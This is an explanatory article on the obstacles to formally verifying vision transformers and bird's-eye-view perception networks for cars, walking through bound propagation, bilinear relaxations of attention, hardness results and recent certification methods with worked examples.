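# Obstacles to verifying vision transformers and bird's-eye-view perception networks

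## What a verifier proves and how a bird's-eye-view network works

Neural network verification applies formal methods to trained neural networks. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a set of possible inputs, usually infinite, and tries to prove that no input in the set can change the network's output in some forbidden way. Such a proof covers every input in the set, including those that nobody has tested.

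Verifiers work best on small networks with simple parts, but camera perception for cars has moved away from those in two ways that make proofs harder. It often uses transformers, which combine information from different parts of an image by multiplying computed values together. It also often merges images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down map of the area around the vehicle.

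Small changes to the input can make such networks much less accurate. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked several object detectors by changing each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. A ten-step gradient attack of this size reduced the mean average precision of BEVFormer, a transformer-based BEV detector, from 37.0 out of 100 on clean images to 6.3.

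### The verification problem

Take an image classifier $f$ that turns an image $x$ into one score per class, and one particular image $x_0$ that it correctly assigns to class $c$. The input set is a box around that image:

$$B = \{\,x : |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i\,\}.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, then $\varepsilon = 1/255$ lets every value move by up to one step of an 8-bit image. These changes are barely visible, but the box is too large to search exhaustively. For a 32 × 32 colour image, it has 3,072 dimensions and $2^{3072}$ corners, and the worst input may not be at a corner.

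The property is a statement about the output, here that no rival class $j$ overtakes $c$. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, who developed the first verification method for transformers, write the question as a minimisation:

$$\delta = \min_{x \in B} \big(f_c(x) - f_j(x)\big).$$

If $\delta > 0$ for every rival, the label cannot change anywhere in the box. The same form works for any linear combination of outputs, so for a driving detector the property might be that the score for "car" at a given place on the map stays above the detection threshold. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so every image needs its own proof.

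Computing $\delta$ exactly is NP-hard, as Shi and colleagues note, even for a simple network whose only nonlinear part is the ReLU function, $\max(0, x)$. Practical verifiers therefore compute a lower bound $\underline{\delta} \le \delta$, which takes much less computation. If $\underline{\delta}$ is positive, so is $\delta$, and the property holds. If $\underline{\delta}$ is negative, the property may or may not hold. For example, if the true minimum is 0.3 but the bound is −0.5, the property is true, but the verifier has not proved it and returns "unknown".

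A verifier can return three verdicts. "Holds" comes with a proof, and "violated" comes with a counterexample, an actual input in the box that breaks the property. "Unknown" covers everything else, including running out of time. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every property as true or false. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Good sound verifiers return "unknown" less often than bad ones.

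An attack searches for a counterexample. Finding one disproves robustness for that image, but failing to find one doesn't prove robustness, because a better search might have succeeded. Over a set of test images, the share with a proof is therefore a lower bound on the true share of robust images, and the share that survived the attack is an upper bound.

The field's annual contest penalises wrong answers much more than it rewards correct ones. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150. When two tools disagree, the tool that reported a violation must produce a counterexample that works when the organisers run it.

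Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating point, so rounding can make an input close to the boundary pass in one implementation and fail in another. A proof about the idealised network therefore comes close to proving the same property of the program on the chip, but does not guarantee it. Earlier contests tolerated small violations of the constraints, which could enlarge the input set slightly and make both "holds" and "violated" acceptable answers in principle. For 2026 the organisers required the counterexample's input to lie exactly in the set. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because their own reference run also uses finite precision.

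### Interval bounds

The simplest way to get a lower bound is a form of bound propagation that pushes intervals through the network one layer at a time. Each pixel value starts with the interval $[x_{0,i} - \varepsilon,\; x_{0,i} + \varepsilon]$. For a neuron that computes a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the smallest possible value comes from using the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The largest value comes from using the opposite ends. ReLU is a nondecreasing function, so it sends $[l, u]$ to $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. For example, it sends $[-1, 1]$ to $[0, 1]$, which is the exact range of outputs.

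Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it drops every relation between values. For example, if $x$ is in $[-1, 1]$, then $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $x$ as if they could vary separately and returns $[-2, 2]$. This happens constantly in real networks, because all the neurons in a layer depend on the same pixels and the next layer adds and subtracts their values.

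A slightly richer example makes it possible to compare methods. Let

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x, \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

For positive $x$ the two terms cancel, and for negative $x$ the result is $-x$, so the true range of $g(x)$ is $[0, 1]$. Suppose we want to prove that $g(x)$ stays above −0.25. Interval arithmetic gives $[0,1] - [-1,1] = [-1, 2]$. The lower bound, −1, is below −0.25, so the verifier returns "unknown".

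### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions of its input, so later calculations still contain $x$ rather than only its range. For $x - x$, the coefficients 1 and −1 add up to 0, so the bound is 0.

ReLU on $[-1, 1]$ needs an actual enclosure. The tightest upper line joins the end points of the graph, $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x + 1)$. For the lower line any $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do, since it stays below 0 on the left and below $x$ on the right. Inserting both into $g$ gives

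$$-(1-\alpha)\,x \;\le\; g(x) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x).$$

Over $[-1, 1]$ the upper expression is at most 1, and the lower expression is at least $-(1-\alpha)$. With slope $\alpha = 0$ the lower bound is −1, no better than the interval bound. With $\alpha = 1$ it is 0, which is exact and proves the property. Both slopes give sound bounds, but for a different weighted sum $\alpha = 0$ could be the better choice. α-CROWN, a member of the CROWN family of verifiers, therefore treats the slopes as free parameters and tunes them by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

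In a deep network the CROWN methods work backward. They start with the quantity of interest, say $f_c - f_j$, as a linear function of the last layer's values. Then they replace each of those values by a linear expression in the layer before, taking the lower line where the coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative (for a lower bound). They repeat this until only the input is left. Following the formula in Shi and colleagues, the result for a box of radius $\varepsilon$ is

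$$\underline{\delta} = \Lambda \cdot x_0 + \Delta - \varepsilon \sum_i |\Lambda_i|,$$

where $\Lambda$ holds one coefficient per pixel value and $\Delta$ is a constant. The last term is the worst case, in which every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that hurts most.

The upper line for ReLU depends on the interval $[l, u]$ of its input, so the verifier needs bounds for the earlier layers before it can draw lines in the later ones. On this interval, ReLU equals $x$ if $l \ge 0$ and 0 if $u \le 0$, and the relaxation is exact in both cases. It loses precision when the interval straddles zero, and the loss grows with the interval's width. For example, the upper line over $[-r, r]$ has height $r/2$ at $x = 0$, where ReLU is 0. A loose bound early in the network therefore makes the lines in later layers looser.

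### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms,

$$c + \sum_j g_j e_j, \qquad e_j \in [-1, 1],$$

and different values may share the same noise terms. If $x$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$, it is just $e_1$, and $x - x = e_1 - e_1 = 0$. Weighted sums pass through a zonotope without any loss.

A nonlinear function needs one new noise term to cover its deviation from a line. For ReLU on $[-1, 1]$ the usual choice is

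$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \in \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} e_1 + \tfrac{1}{4} e_2 ,$$

a band of slope ½ that contains the whole graph. Subtracting $x = e_1$ leaves $\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2} e_1 + \tfrac{1}{4} e_2$, whose range is $[-\tfrac{1}{2}, 1]$. That beats the intervals and still fails to prove that $g$ stays above −0.25. The top and bottom of the band have to be parallel, so the lower edge cannot take the slope 1 that made the linear relaxation exact. A lower line with $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$ would have given −½ too.

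A verifier can pass a zonotope forward through the network once, without returning to the input for every bound. The computation grows with the number of noise terms, and each ReLU whose input range straddles zero adds another.

### Branch and bound

The methods so far are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. For $g$, the natural split is at $x = 0$. On the left half, ReLU is 0 and $g(x) = -x$, which lies in $[0, 1]$. On the right half, ReLU is $x$, and linear bounds give $x - x = 0$. The bounds are exact in both cases, whatever slope the verifier started with.

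The bounding method still matters after splitting. On the right half, intervals still give $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1, 1]$. A piece of width $w$ there has an interval lower bound of $-w$, so an interval-based search needs at least five pieces to prove what linear bounds prove in one.

In a ReLU network, the verifier splits on neurons whose input could be either negative or positive. With $n$ of them there are up to $2^n$ cases, or about $10^{15}$ for $n = 50$, so the method depends on settling most cases early. A case with a positive lower bound needs no further splitting, and a single counterexample ends the search. The procedure is complete because a ReLU network becomes linear once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive. The smooth functions in a transformer never become linear, so splitting shrinks the relaxation error without removing it, and the search can run forever if a property holds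 with zero margin.

The strongest current tools combine these techniques. α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list in first place among thirteen tools in 2026, runs linear bound propagation on a graphics processor inside a branch-and-bound search. It uses the constraints from each split when it computes the bounds, and it can also split on nonlinear functions other than ReLU. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem to an exact integer-programming solver. A complete search must still finish within the time limit. The contest allows at most six hours for each set of problems, or 3.6 minutes per image for a set of a hundred images.

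### The transformer block

A vision transformer first cuts an image into square patches. It turns each patch into a token by flattening the pixels into a vector, multiplying it by a learned matrix and adding a vector that encodes the patch's position. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model, an image of 448 × 280 pixels yields 32 × 20 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which the model reduces to 160 tokens by halving the resolution in both directions. Vehicles often carry six to ten cameras, which together would produce thousands of tokens at each moment without such compression.

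The tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$ then pass through a stack of blocks that have the same structure but different weights. In the common arrangement for images, each block does the following.

1. It normalizes each token. With $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ as the mean and variance of the entries of $z_i$, layer normalization computes $\hat z_i = \gamma \odot (z_i - \mu_i)/\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \eta} + \beta$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
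2. It computes three vectors per token by multiplication with learned matrices: a query $q_i = W_Q \hat z_i$, a key $k_i = W_K \hat z_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V \hat z_i$.
3. It compares every query with every key. The attention score is $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query vector.
4. It turns the scores of each query into attention weights by softmax, $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}$. The weights are positive and sum to 1.
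5. It forms the weighted sum $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$.
6. It adds the result back to the original token, $u_i = z_i + W_O\, o_i$. This is the residual connection.
7. It normalizes $u_i$ and sends it through a small two-layer perceptron, $W_2\, \phi(W_1 \hat u_i + b_1) + b_2$, with $\phi$ a smooth relative of ReLU. A second residual connection adds the output to $u_i$.

As an example of steps 4 and 5, if one query's scores for two tokens are 0 and 1.1, the exponentials are 1 and about 3, so the weights are about ¼ and ¾. If the tokens' values were the single numbers 0 and 8, the output would be about 6. In practice, a block runs several such heads side by side, each with its own three matrices, and joins their outputs before multiplying by $W_O$. With 160 tokens, each head computes 160 × 160 = 25,600 scores.

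A verifier can easily handle multiplications by weight matrices and residual additions because both are linear. The other operations are nonlinear, and attention is harder to enclose than ReLU because steps 3 and 5 multiply two quantities that both vary with the input.

### From camera images to a map

A car with six cameras could run a separate detector on each image and merge the results afterwards. The chip maker Texas Instruments calls this the traditional approach and lists its drawbacks as accumulated delay, extra memory, and inconsistencies where camera views meet. A BEV network merges the images into a common map before detecting objects. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) add in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* that this map makes it easier to combine data from successive moments, and that prediction and planning need their input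 in map form anyway.

*AutoE2E* (2026), an open-source driving model from the Autoware Foundation's Robotaxi Working Group, contains all the usual stages and specifies them in full.

The *image backbone* comes first. This ordinary vision network processes each camera's image separately, turning it into a grid of feature vectors. AutoE2E uses ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on six images of 512 × 512 pixels. Other designs use a vision transformer instead.

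The *view transformation* then moves the features from image coordinates to map coordinates. The map in AutoE2E is a grid of 300 × 200 cells, each 0.6 metres wide, that reaches 120 metres ahead of the car, 60 metres behind it and 60 to either side. Each cell has its own BEV query, a vector of 256 numbers that gathers image features by attention over six layers. To work out where a place on the road appears in each image, the network needs every camera's lens properties and its position and orientation on the car. Texas Instruments warns that an error in either the lens properties or the camera's placement directly affects the position of the detected objects. A verifier that perturbs only pixels treats these calibration numbers as constants.

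The third stage is *fusion with earlier frames*. A single set of images reveals little about how fast things move, so AutoE2E builds a map for the present moment and for seven earlier ones at half-second intervals. It stacks the eight maps and compresses them into one with a convolutional network. Each output thus depends on 48 camera images plus a high-resolution front view. Anyone verifying such a network has to decide whether to let the older images vary too or to treat the earlier maps as fixed.

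The last part is the *output head*, which reads the finished map. In a detector, it returns boxes, each with a class, a size and a velocity. Other heads label each cell as road or lane marking, or predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. The head in AutoE2E is a planner. For each of 64 future time steps, it reads the map at 16 points and returns an acceleration and a curvature. The 64 pairs of values give a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

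BEV networks differ most in their view transformation, and Xie and colleagues sort them into two families by whether they estimate depth explicitly. Networks such as BEVDet and BEVDepth predict the depth at each pixel and use it to place image features in space. Networks such as BEVFormer and DETR3D start from queries in map or 3D coordinates and gather image features by attention and sampling.

A BEV network therefore need not be a transformer. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, BEVDet and BEVDepth build a map without transformer blocks. DETR3D uses transformer blocks but has no map grid, only object queries, each standing for one possible object. BEVFormer has both. Some obstacles to verification come from attention and others from the geometry of the map, so only one kind may apply to a given network.

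### Use in vehicles

The clearest evidence from a production car concerns the BMW iX3. In the September 2025 press release for the car's driving system, Qualcomm (2025), which developed the perception software, attributes part of the system's performance to low-level perception with a BEV architecture. Qualcomm says the system is validated in more than 60 countries and offers it to all carmakers. In a companion post, Qualcomm (2025) specifies that the bird's-eye view uses radar as well as cameras, so a proof about camera pixels alone would not cover the radar input. Qualcomm does not specify in the release which kind of view transformation the network uses, although the kind greatly affects how hard the network would be to verify.

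Suppliers describe BEV as standard equipment for driver assistance. Texas Instruments, which sells chips for these systems, counts it among the "fundamental building blocks" of sensor fusion at Level 2 and slightly above, where the car steers and brakes but the driver has to supervise. The company ships its chips with a six-camera demonstration that uses a small convolutional backbone. There are signs that transformers are being brought to the same hardware. According to the trade site aeemobility, Bosch and Texas Instruments are working closely on optimising transformer models such as BEVFormer for automotive chips. Elektroniknet's *Wenn KI-Modelle und Hardware zusammenwachsen* reported in July 2026 that the two companies had shown BEV perception for driver assistance at the embedded world trade fair, though an exhibit is not evidence of use in cars on sale. Autoware Foundation's *From BEVDet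 to BEVFormer* describes how MulticoreWare added two BEV detectors to the foundation's open-source driving software.

Driving software is shifting toward end-to-end models, which learn to turn sensor data into a planned path within one network. This shift could make the map unnecessary, but an end-to-end model can still contain one. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes models that also receive training signals for perception from models that learn actions only. *AutoE2E* keeps a complete BEV stage, taken from the released weights of BEVFormer v2 and frozen during training, and builds its planner on top. It is an early research release, and its developers have not yet shown validated driving in which the model's own decisions determine its next sensor input.

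Other recent models don't rely on a BEV map. *Alpamayo-R1*, which NVIDIA has tested on public roads, by default passes patch tokens from each camera directly to a language-model backbone. To save tokens, an optional encoder first merges the camera views into three perpendicular feature planes, one of which is horizontal and resembles a top-down map. *Driving on Registers* (2026) presents a planner that condenses each camera's view into a few tokens and has no intermediate BEV representation. Both models are still transformers, so their attention layers remain hard to verify even when there is no view transformation.

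It is less clear whether carmakers' networks have a map inside them. NVIDIA describes the software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end system for the core driving, with a classical safety system running in parallel. Rivian says it trains its platform end to end and fuses camera and radar data early. Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. All three descriptions would fit a network with or without such a map.

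## Bounding the products inside attention

Attention multiplies uncertain quantities by each other in two places, whereas a ReLU network multiplies them only by fixed weights. The scores come from multiplying queries by keys, and the weighted sums come from multiplying attention weights by values. All four quantities can change when the pixels change.

Shi and colleagues call this problem cross-nonlinearity. A head with 160 tokens and 64 coordinates per query needs about 1.6 million products for its 25,600 scores, and about as many again for the weighted sums. The verifier has to enclose each product, so each enclosure must take very little computation.

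### Four planes around a product

Suppose earlier bounds put $q$ in $[q_L, q_U]$ and $k$ in $[k_L, k_U]$. Neither $q - q_L$ nor $k - k_L$ can be negative, so $(q - q_L)(k - k_L) \ge 0$. Multiplying out and moving everything except $qk$ to the other side gives a lower bound that is linear in $q$ and $k$. The other three ways of pairing a distance from an end of one interval with a distance from an end of the other give three more bounds:

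$$
\begin{aligned}
L_1 &= k_L q + q_L k - q_L k_L \;\le\; qk, & \qquad qk \;&\le\; U_1 = k_U q + q_L k - q_L k_U, \\
L_2 &= k_U q + q_U k - q_U k_U \;\le\; qk, & \qquad qk \;&\le\; U_2 = k_L q + q_U k - q_U k_L .
\end{aligned}
$$

The graph of $qk$ over the box is a saddle, with two planes below it and two above.

The derivation also shows that the gap between $qk$ and $L_1$ is $(q - q_L)(k - k_L)$. It is zero along two edges of the box and largest at the opposite corner, where both factors equal the full widths of their intervals. If $r_q$ and $r_k$ are the half-widths, the worst error is $2r_q \cdot 2r_k = 4 r_q r_k$. The other three planes have the same worst error at other corners. For example, if $q$ lies in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and $k$ in $[1.9, 2.1]$, the product at the upper corner is 2.31 and $L_1$ is 2.27, so the error is 0.04.

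An attention score sums one such product per coordinate, so the errors add up. With 64 coordinates and half-widths of 0.1, the worst-case total error is $64 \times 0.04 = 2.56$, or 0.32 after the score is divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so this error alone can change a token's exponential by a factor of about 1.4. The error grows with the square of the half-widths, so at half-widths of 0.5 it is 8, and the factor is about 3,000. Loose bounds in one layer therefore cause more error in the next layer's products than they would in a weighted sum.

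Shi and colleagues use only $L_1$ and $U_1$. They look for the plane that leaves the least volume between itself and the surface, and they give its coefficients in closed form. But $L_2$ leaves the same volume as $L_1$, because the average gap over the box is $r_q r_k$ for both. The better choice between them therefore depends not on volume but on how the rest of the network uses the product.

Taking the higher of the two lower planes at each point would cut the worst error from $4 r_q r_k$ to $r_q r_k$. In the example with 64 coordinates, it would fall from 0.32 to 0.08. But the higher of two planes is not a linear function. A verifier that kept both planes for every product would have two options per coordinate, or $2^{64}$ combinations for a single score.

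### When query and key move together

All four planes depend only on the intervals for $q$ and $k$, so they ignore any relation between the two. In the extreme case where $q = k = x$ with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, the product is $x^2$, which lies in $[0, 1]$. But the box for $q$ and $k$ also contains the corners $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, where the product is $-1$, so the range over the box is $[-1, 1]$.

Keeping $x$ in the formula, which let linear relaxation handle $x - x$, doesn't help here. Substituting $q = k = x$ turns the lower planes into $L_1 = -2x - 1$ and $L_2 = 2x - 1$, and both equal −1 at $x = 0$. No lower plane that is valid on the whole box can be higher there, because it must be at or below −1 at the corners $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and therefore also at their midpoint, $x = 0$. Either plane alone gives a looser bound than interval arithmetic, since its minimum over $[-1, 1]$ is −3.

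Splitting the range at $x = 0$ fixes this example. On $[0, 1]$ both lower ends are 0, so $L_1$ is 0 everywhere and the lower bound is exact. On $[-1, 0]$, $L_2$ is 0 everywhere and the lower bound is again exact. In a network, though, the coordinates of $q$ and $k$ depend on many inputs, and there may be no small set of splits that separates the cases.

Such relations are common in attention. Every token's score with itself is the dot product of a query and a key computed from the same vector. After the first block, every token can depend on the entire image, so the query and key of different tokens share inputs too.

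The second multiplication has the same weakness. Suppose a head attends to two tokens. The first has a fixed score of 0 and a fixed value of −1. The second has score $t/2$ and value $-2t$, where $t$ is in $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$, so its value falls as its score rises. The largest output occurs at $t = -\tfrac12$, where the second token has value 1 but a weight of only 0.438, and the output is $0.438 - 0.562 = -0.124$. A verifier that bounds the weight and the value separately has to allow the highest weight, 0.562, together with the highest value, 1, so its upper bound is $0.562 - 0.438 = +0.124$. The output is always negative, but this verifier cannot prove it.

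*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) uses a family of examples that includes this one to show that no method limited to these two ranges can do better. Linear relaxations have more information because they also keep each quantity's linear dependence on the input.

### Blending the planes

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to use both planes and still end up with one. Their method, BuFFeT, starts by writing the lower of the two upper planes with a ReLU:

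$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2).$$

This ReLU is not part of the network. It appears only in the verifier's formula, where the verifier can relax it like any other. Replacing $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ by its lower line $\alpha y$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, gives

$$qk \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,U_1 + \alpha\, U_2 ,$$

and the lower planes combine in the same way. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the 2020 method, and with $\alpha = 1$ it uses the opposite pair of planes. At $\alpha = \tfrac12$ the worst error is $2 r_q r_k$, half that of either plane alone, or 0.16 in the 64-coordinate example.

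Any weighted average of two valid planes is also valid, so the formula needs no ReLU. But the ReLU form lets BuFFeT use methods that researchers have spent years developing to choose $\alpha$ for ordinary ReLU networks.

The paper borrows two methods for setting $\alpha$. The rule-based version sets $\alpha$ to 0 or 1, depending on whether the range of the ReLU's input extends further below zero or further above it. The paper's formula computes this range from the interval ends of $q$ and $k$, which always gives the symmetric range $[-4r_q r_k,\, 4r_q r_k]$. The rule as stated covers only unequal distances, so it does not determine $\alpha$ here. Where the rule-based version differs from the baseline, the difference may come from how the program breaks ties, or from tighter ranges than the formula gives.

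The optimised version tunes every $\alpha$ by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the margin, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. It can stop as soon as that bound is positive, because every intermediate $\alpha$ gives a sound bound.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on text classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. They trained transformers with one, two, three and six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, on each of two datasets. Each of the ten resulting models had 140 verification tasks, for 1,400 in total. Each task was to find the largest perturbation of a single word's vector for which the verifier could still prove that the label would not change. The baseline was the verifier of Shi and colleagues.

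With one layer, there was almost no difference between BuFFeT and the baseline. With six layers, BuFFeT's rule-based version verified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the baseline's, and its optimised version up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. These are the best cases, but BuFFeT's medians also improved relative to the baseline's as depth increased. The rule-based version did worse than the baseline on some tasks with the six-layer Yelp model and with TinyBERT. The optimised version did worse on only one task.

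With optimisation, verification took between 34 and 97 times as long as the baseline across all ten models. On the six-layer model for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the baseline took 11 seconds on average, the rule-based version 13 seconds and the optimised version 974 seconds, using two graphics processors. Some of that time may be avoidable. In one run that began from random values of $\alpha$, the bound needed about 600 steps to match the baseline, and Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the baseline's choice instead.

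The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. In a smaller test at a fixed radius on a three-layer model, optimizing the planes raised the lower bound on the margin by only 0.46% on average. Adding a tighter relaxation of softmax raised the gain to 1.6%. All the tests perturb one word and use a simplified normalization that does not divide by the standard deviation. A camera perturbation changes every token at once, so the gains may not carry over to images.

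### The cost of bounding each product separately

However well a verifier chooses $\alpha$, it still bounds each product on its own. A small example shows why this is a limit. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ each lie in $[-1, 1]$, and consider

$$-xy - yz - zx .$$

Each term can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 3. The term $-xy$ reaches 1 only if $x$ and $y$ are at opposite ends of their ranges, and three numbers cannot all be opposite to one another, so the three terms cannot all reach 1 at once. The true maximum is 1. No combination of planes gives a bound below 3, because each term's upper plane is at least 1 at the centre of the box, and the three planes therefore sum to at least 3 there.

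Ataei proves a general version of this. Near the original input, a network is approximately linear, and the linear terms add no excess to the bound because they cancel correctly. Subtracting the linear part of a product leaves $(q - q_0)(k - k_0)$, where $q_0$ and $k_0$ are the original values. This remainder is zero at the original input, but any plane that stays above it on the whole box must be at least $r_q r_k$ at the centre, by the same argument from opposite corners as in the $x^2$ example. The original input is at the centre of every product's box, so the excesses all occur there and add up, each multiplied by its product's weight in the final result.

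The verifier's bound is therefore a sum of separate maxima, one for each product, whereas the true worst case is the maximum of the sum over inputs that all the products share. The result applies to any method that gives each operation its own linear bounds, including CROWN, α-CROWN and BuFFeT's blended planes. For a single layer of operations, the lower limit on the excess doesn't depend on the slopes, which is consistent with BuFFeT's small gains on one-layer models. In deeper networks, the slopes chosen in later layers affect how much earlier errors count, so optimising the slopes can tighten the bound more.

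### When the exact worst case is out of reach

Finding the exact maximum while handling all the products jointly is NP-hard for general networks, and it can be NP-hard even for a single attention head. Ataei considers the problem of maximizing a linear function of the output of one head whose weights are fixed and whose tokens vary. If the query also varies, this problem is NP-hard over boxes, even with only two tokens.

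The proof uses the maximum-cut problem, which asks how to split the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Maximizing $-xy - yz - zx$ is a small instance of this problem, where the graph is a triangle and each variable is +1 or −1 depending on its point's group. Each term is 1 when its two points are in different groups and −1 when they are in the same one. At most two of the triangle's three links can run between the groups, so the maximum is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$.

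To encode a large instance in attention, Ataei fills the query with a list of numbers $u$ and the other token with a list $u'$, where every entry may range over $[-1, 1]$. The head's weights make the first score proportional to $u^\top Q u'$ for a matrix $Q$ built from the links, and hold the second score at 0. The two values are fixed at 1 and 0, so the output is just the first token's attention weight,

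$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-u^\top Q u'/T}},$$

where $T$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $Q$. This increases with $u^\top Q u'$, whose maximum is four times the largest number of links that any grouping can separate. Anyone who could always determine whether the output can exceed a given threshold could therefore solve maximum cut. Two tokens suffice because the difficulty comes from the number of coordinates.

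Approximation is also hard. Ataei shows that if the score can vary over a range of between 1.12 and 2, no efficient algorithm can always come within 1/200 of the output's total range, unless P = NP. The Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard certain problems are to approximate, implies that no efficient method can guarantee a factor below about 1.7 for the largest possible score, the maximum of $u^\top Q u'$.

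These results concern worst-case heads and inputs, and trained heads may be easier. They also depend on the shape of the input set. If the two tokens in this construction vary in balls instead of boxes, the exact answer is easy to compute, but the general question for balls is open.

### An exact answer for fixed queries

If the query cannot change, the problem becomes tractable. Each score is then a linear function of one key's token, and so is that token's value along the chosen output direction, $h_j$. The output is a ratio,

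$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

and it can reach a number $\lambda$ exactly when $\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda)$ can reach zero. Each term of this sum depends on a single token. The algorithm can therefore maximise the terms one by one and add up the results without any loss. The total falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises, and the $\lambda$ at which it reaches zero is the exact worst case.

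The two-token example above has a fixed query, so the method applies. At $\lambda = -0.124$, the fixed token contributes $-1 + 0.124 = -0.876$. The moving token contributes at most $e^{-0.25}(1 + 0.124) = 0.876$, at $t = -\tfrac12$. These sum to zero, so the exact maximum is $-0.124$. Using separate ranges for weight and value gave an upper bound of $+0.124$.

The method works for boxes and ellipsoids, and it took a median of 0.13 seconds on heads of the language model GPT-2. Some BEV networks also have fixed queries, because their learned queries start out the same for every image. However, the result assumes that the keys vary independently. Keys computed from overlapping sets of pixels do not vary independently, so for them the method gives a sound bound that may be too high.

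### Bounding the products together

Ataei develops a relaxation that treats the products jointly when the queries vary. It puts all of a head's uncertain quantities, which are the changes to its tokens and its attention weights, in one long vector. It then introduces a new variable for every product of two entries and arranges these variables in a matrix. The scores and the output are linear functions of this matrix, so the products no longer need bounding planes.

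The new variables must of course behave like products. For a single quantity $x$ with a variable $Y$ standing for $x^2$, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ x & Y \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $Y = x^2$, this matrix is positive semidefinite, which here means that $Y \ge x^2$. The relaxation keeps this inequality and drops the requirement that $Y = x^2$, because only the inequality is convex. Since $x^2 \ge 0$, the inequality gives the exact lower bound $Y \ge 0$, which no plane on the box could give. For $-xy - yz - zx$, the same kind of matrix gives an upper bound of 1.5, compared with 3 from separate bounds and a true maximum of 1.

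The full method adds constraints that relate the attention weights to the scores through softmax, then solves the resulting conic optimisation problem. Ordinary solvers return slightly inaccurate answers, which could make a bound unsound, so Ataei computes a corrected bound that holds whatever the solver's error.

The advantage is greatest for small perturbations. The certificate's error shrinks with the square of the radius, while the amount the output can change shrinks in proportion to the radius, so halving the radius roughly halves the error relative to that change. With interval bounds, the error remains a fixed fraction of the change however small the perturbation.

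### The test on GPT-2

Ataei tested the certificate on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small with five short prompts. Each token could move within a ball whose radius was a small percentage of the token's length. In the comparison with CROWN and α-CROWN, each head attended to five tokens. The table gives the median amount by which each bound exceeded the worst case, divided by the total distance the output could move. A value of 1 means the bound overshot by that entire distance.

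| Query | Radius, relative to token length | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Fixed | 2% | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| Varying | 1% | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

The reference is the exact worst case for fixed queries and the worst input found by search for varying queries. The certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. With a fixed query, its advantage was about fourfold at every radius. With a varying query, its advantage over CROWN grew with the radius, from about 8 to 22 times. Increasing α-CROWN's optimisation from 20 to 500 steps changed the median ratio of its error to the certificate's by less than 0.1%.

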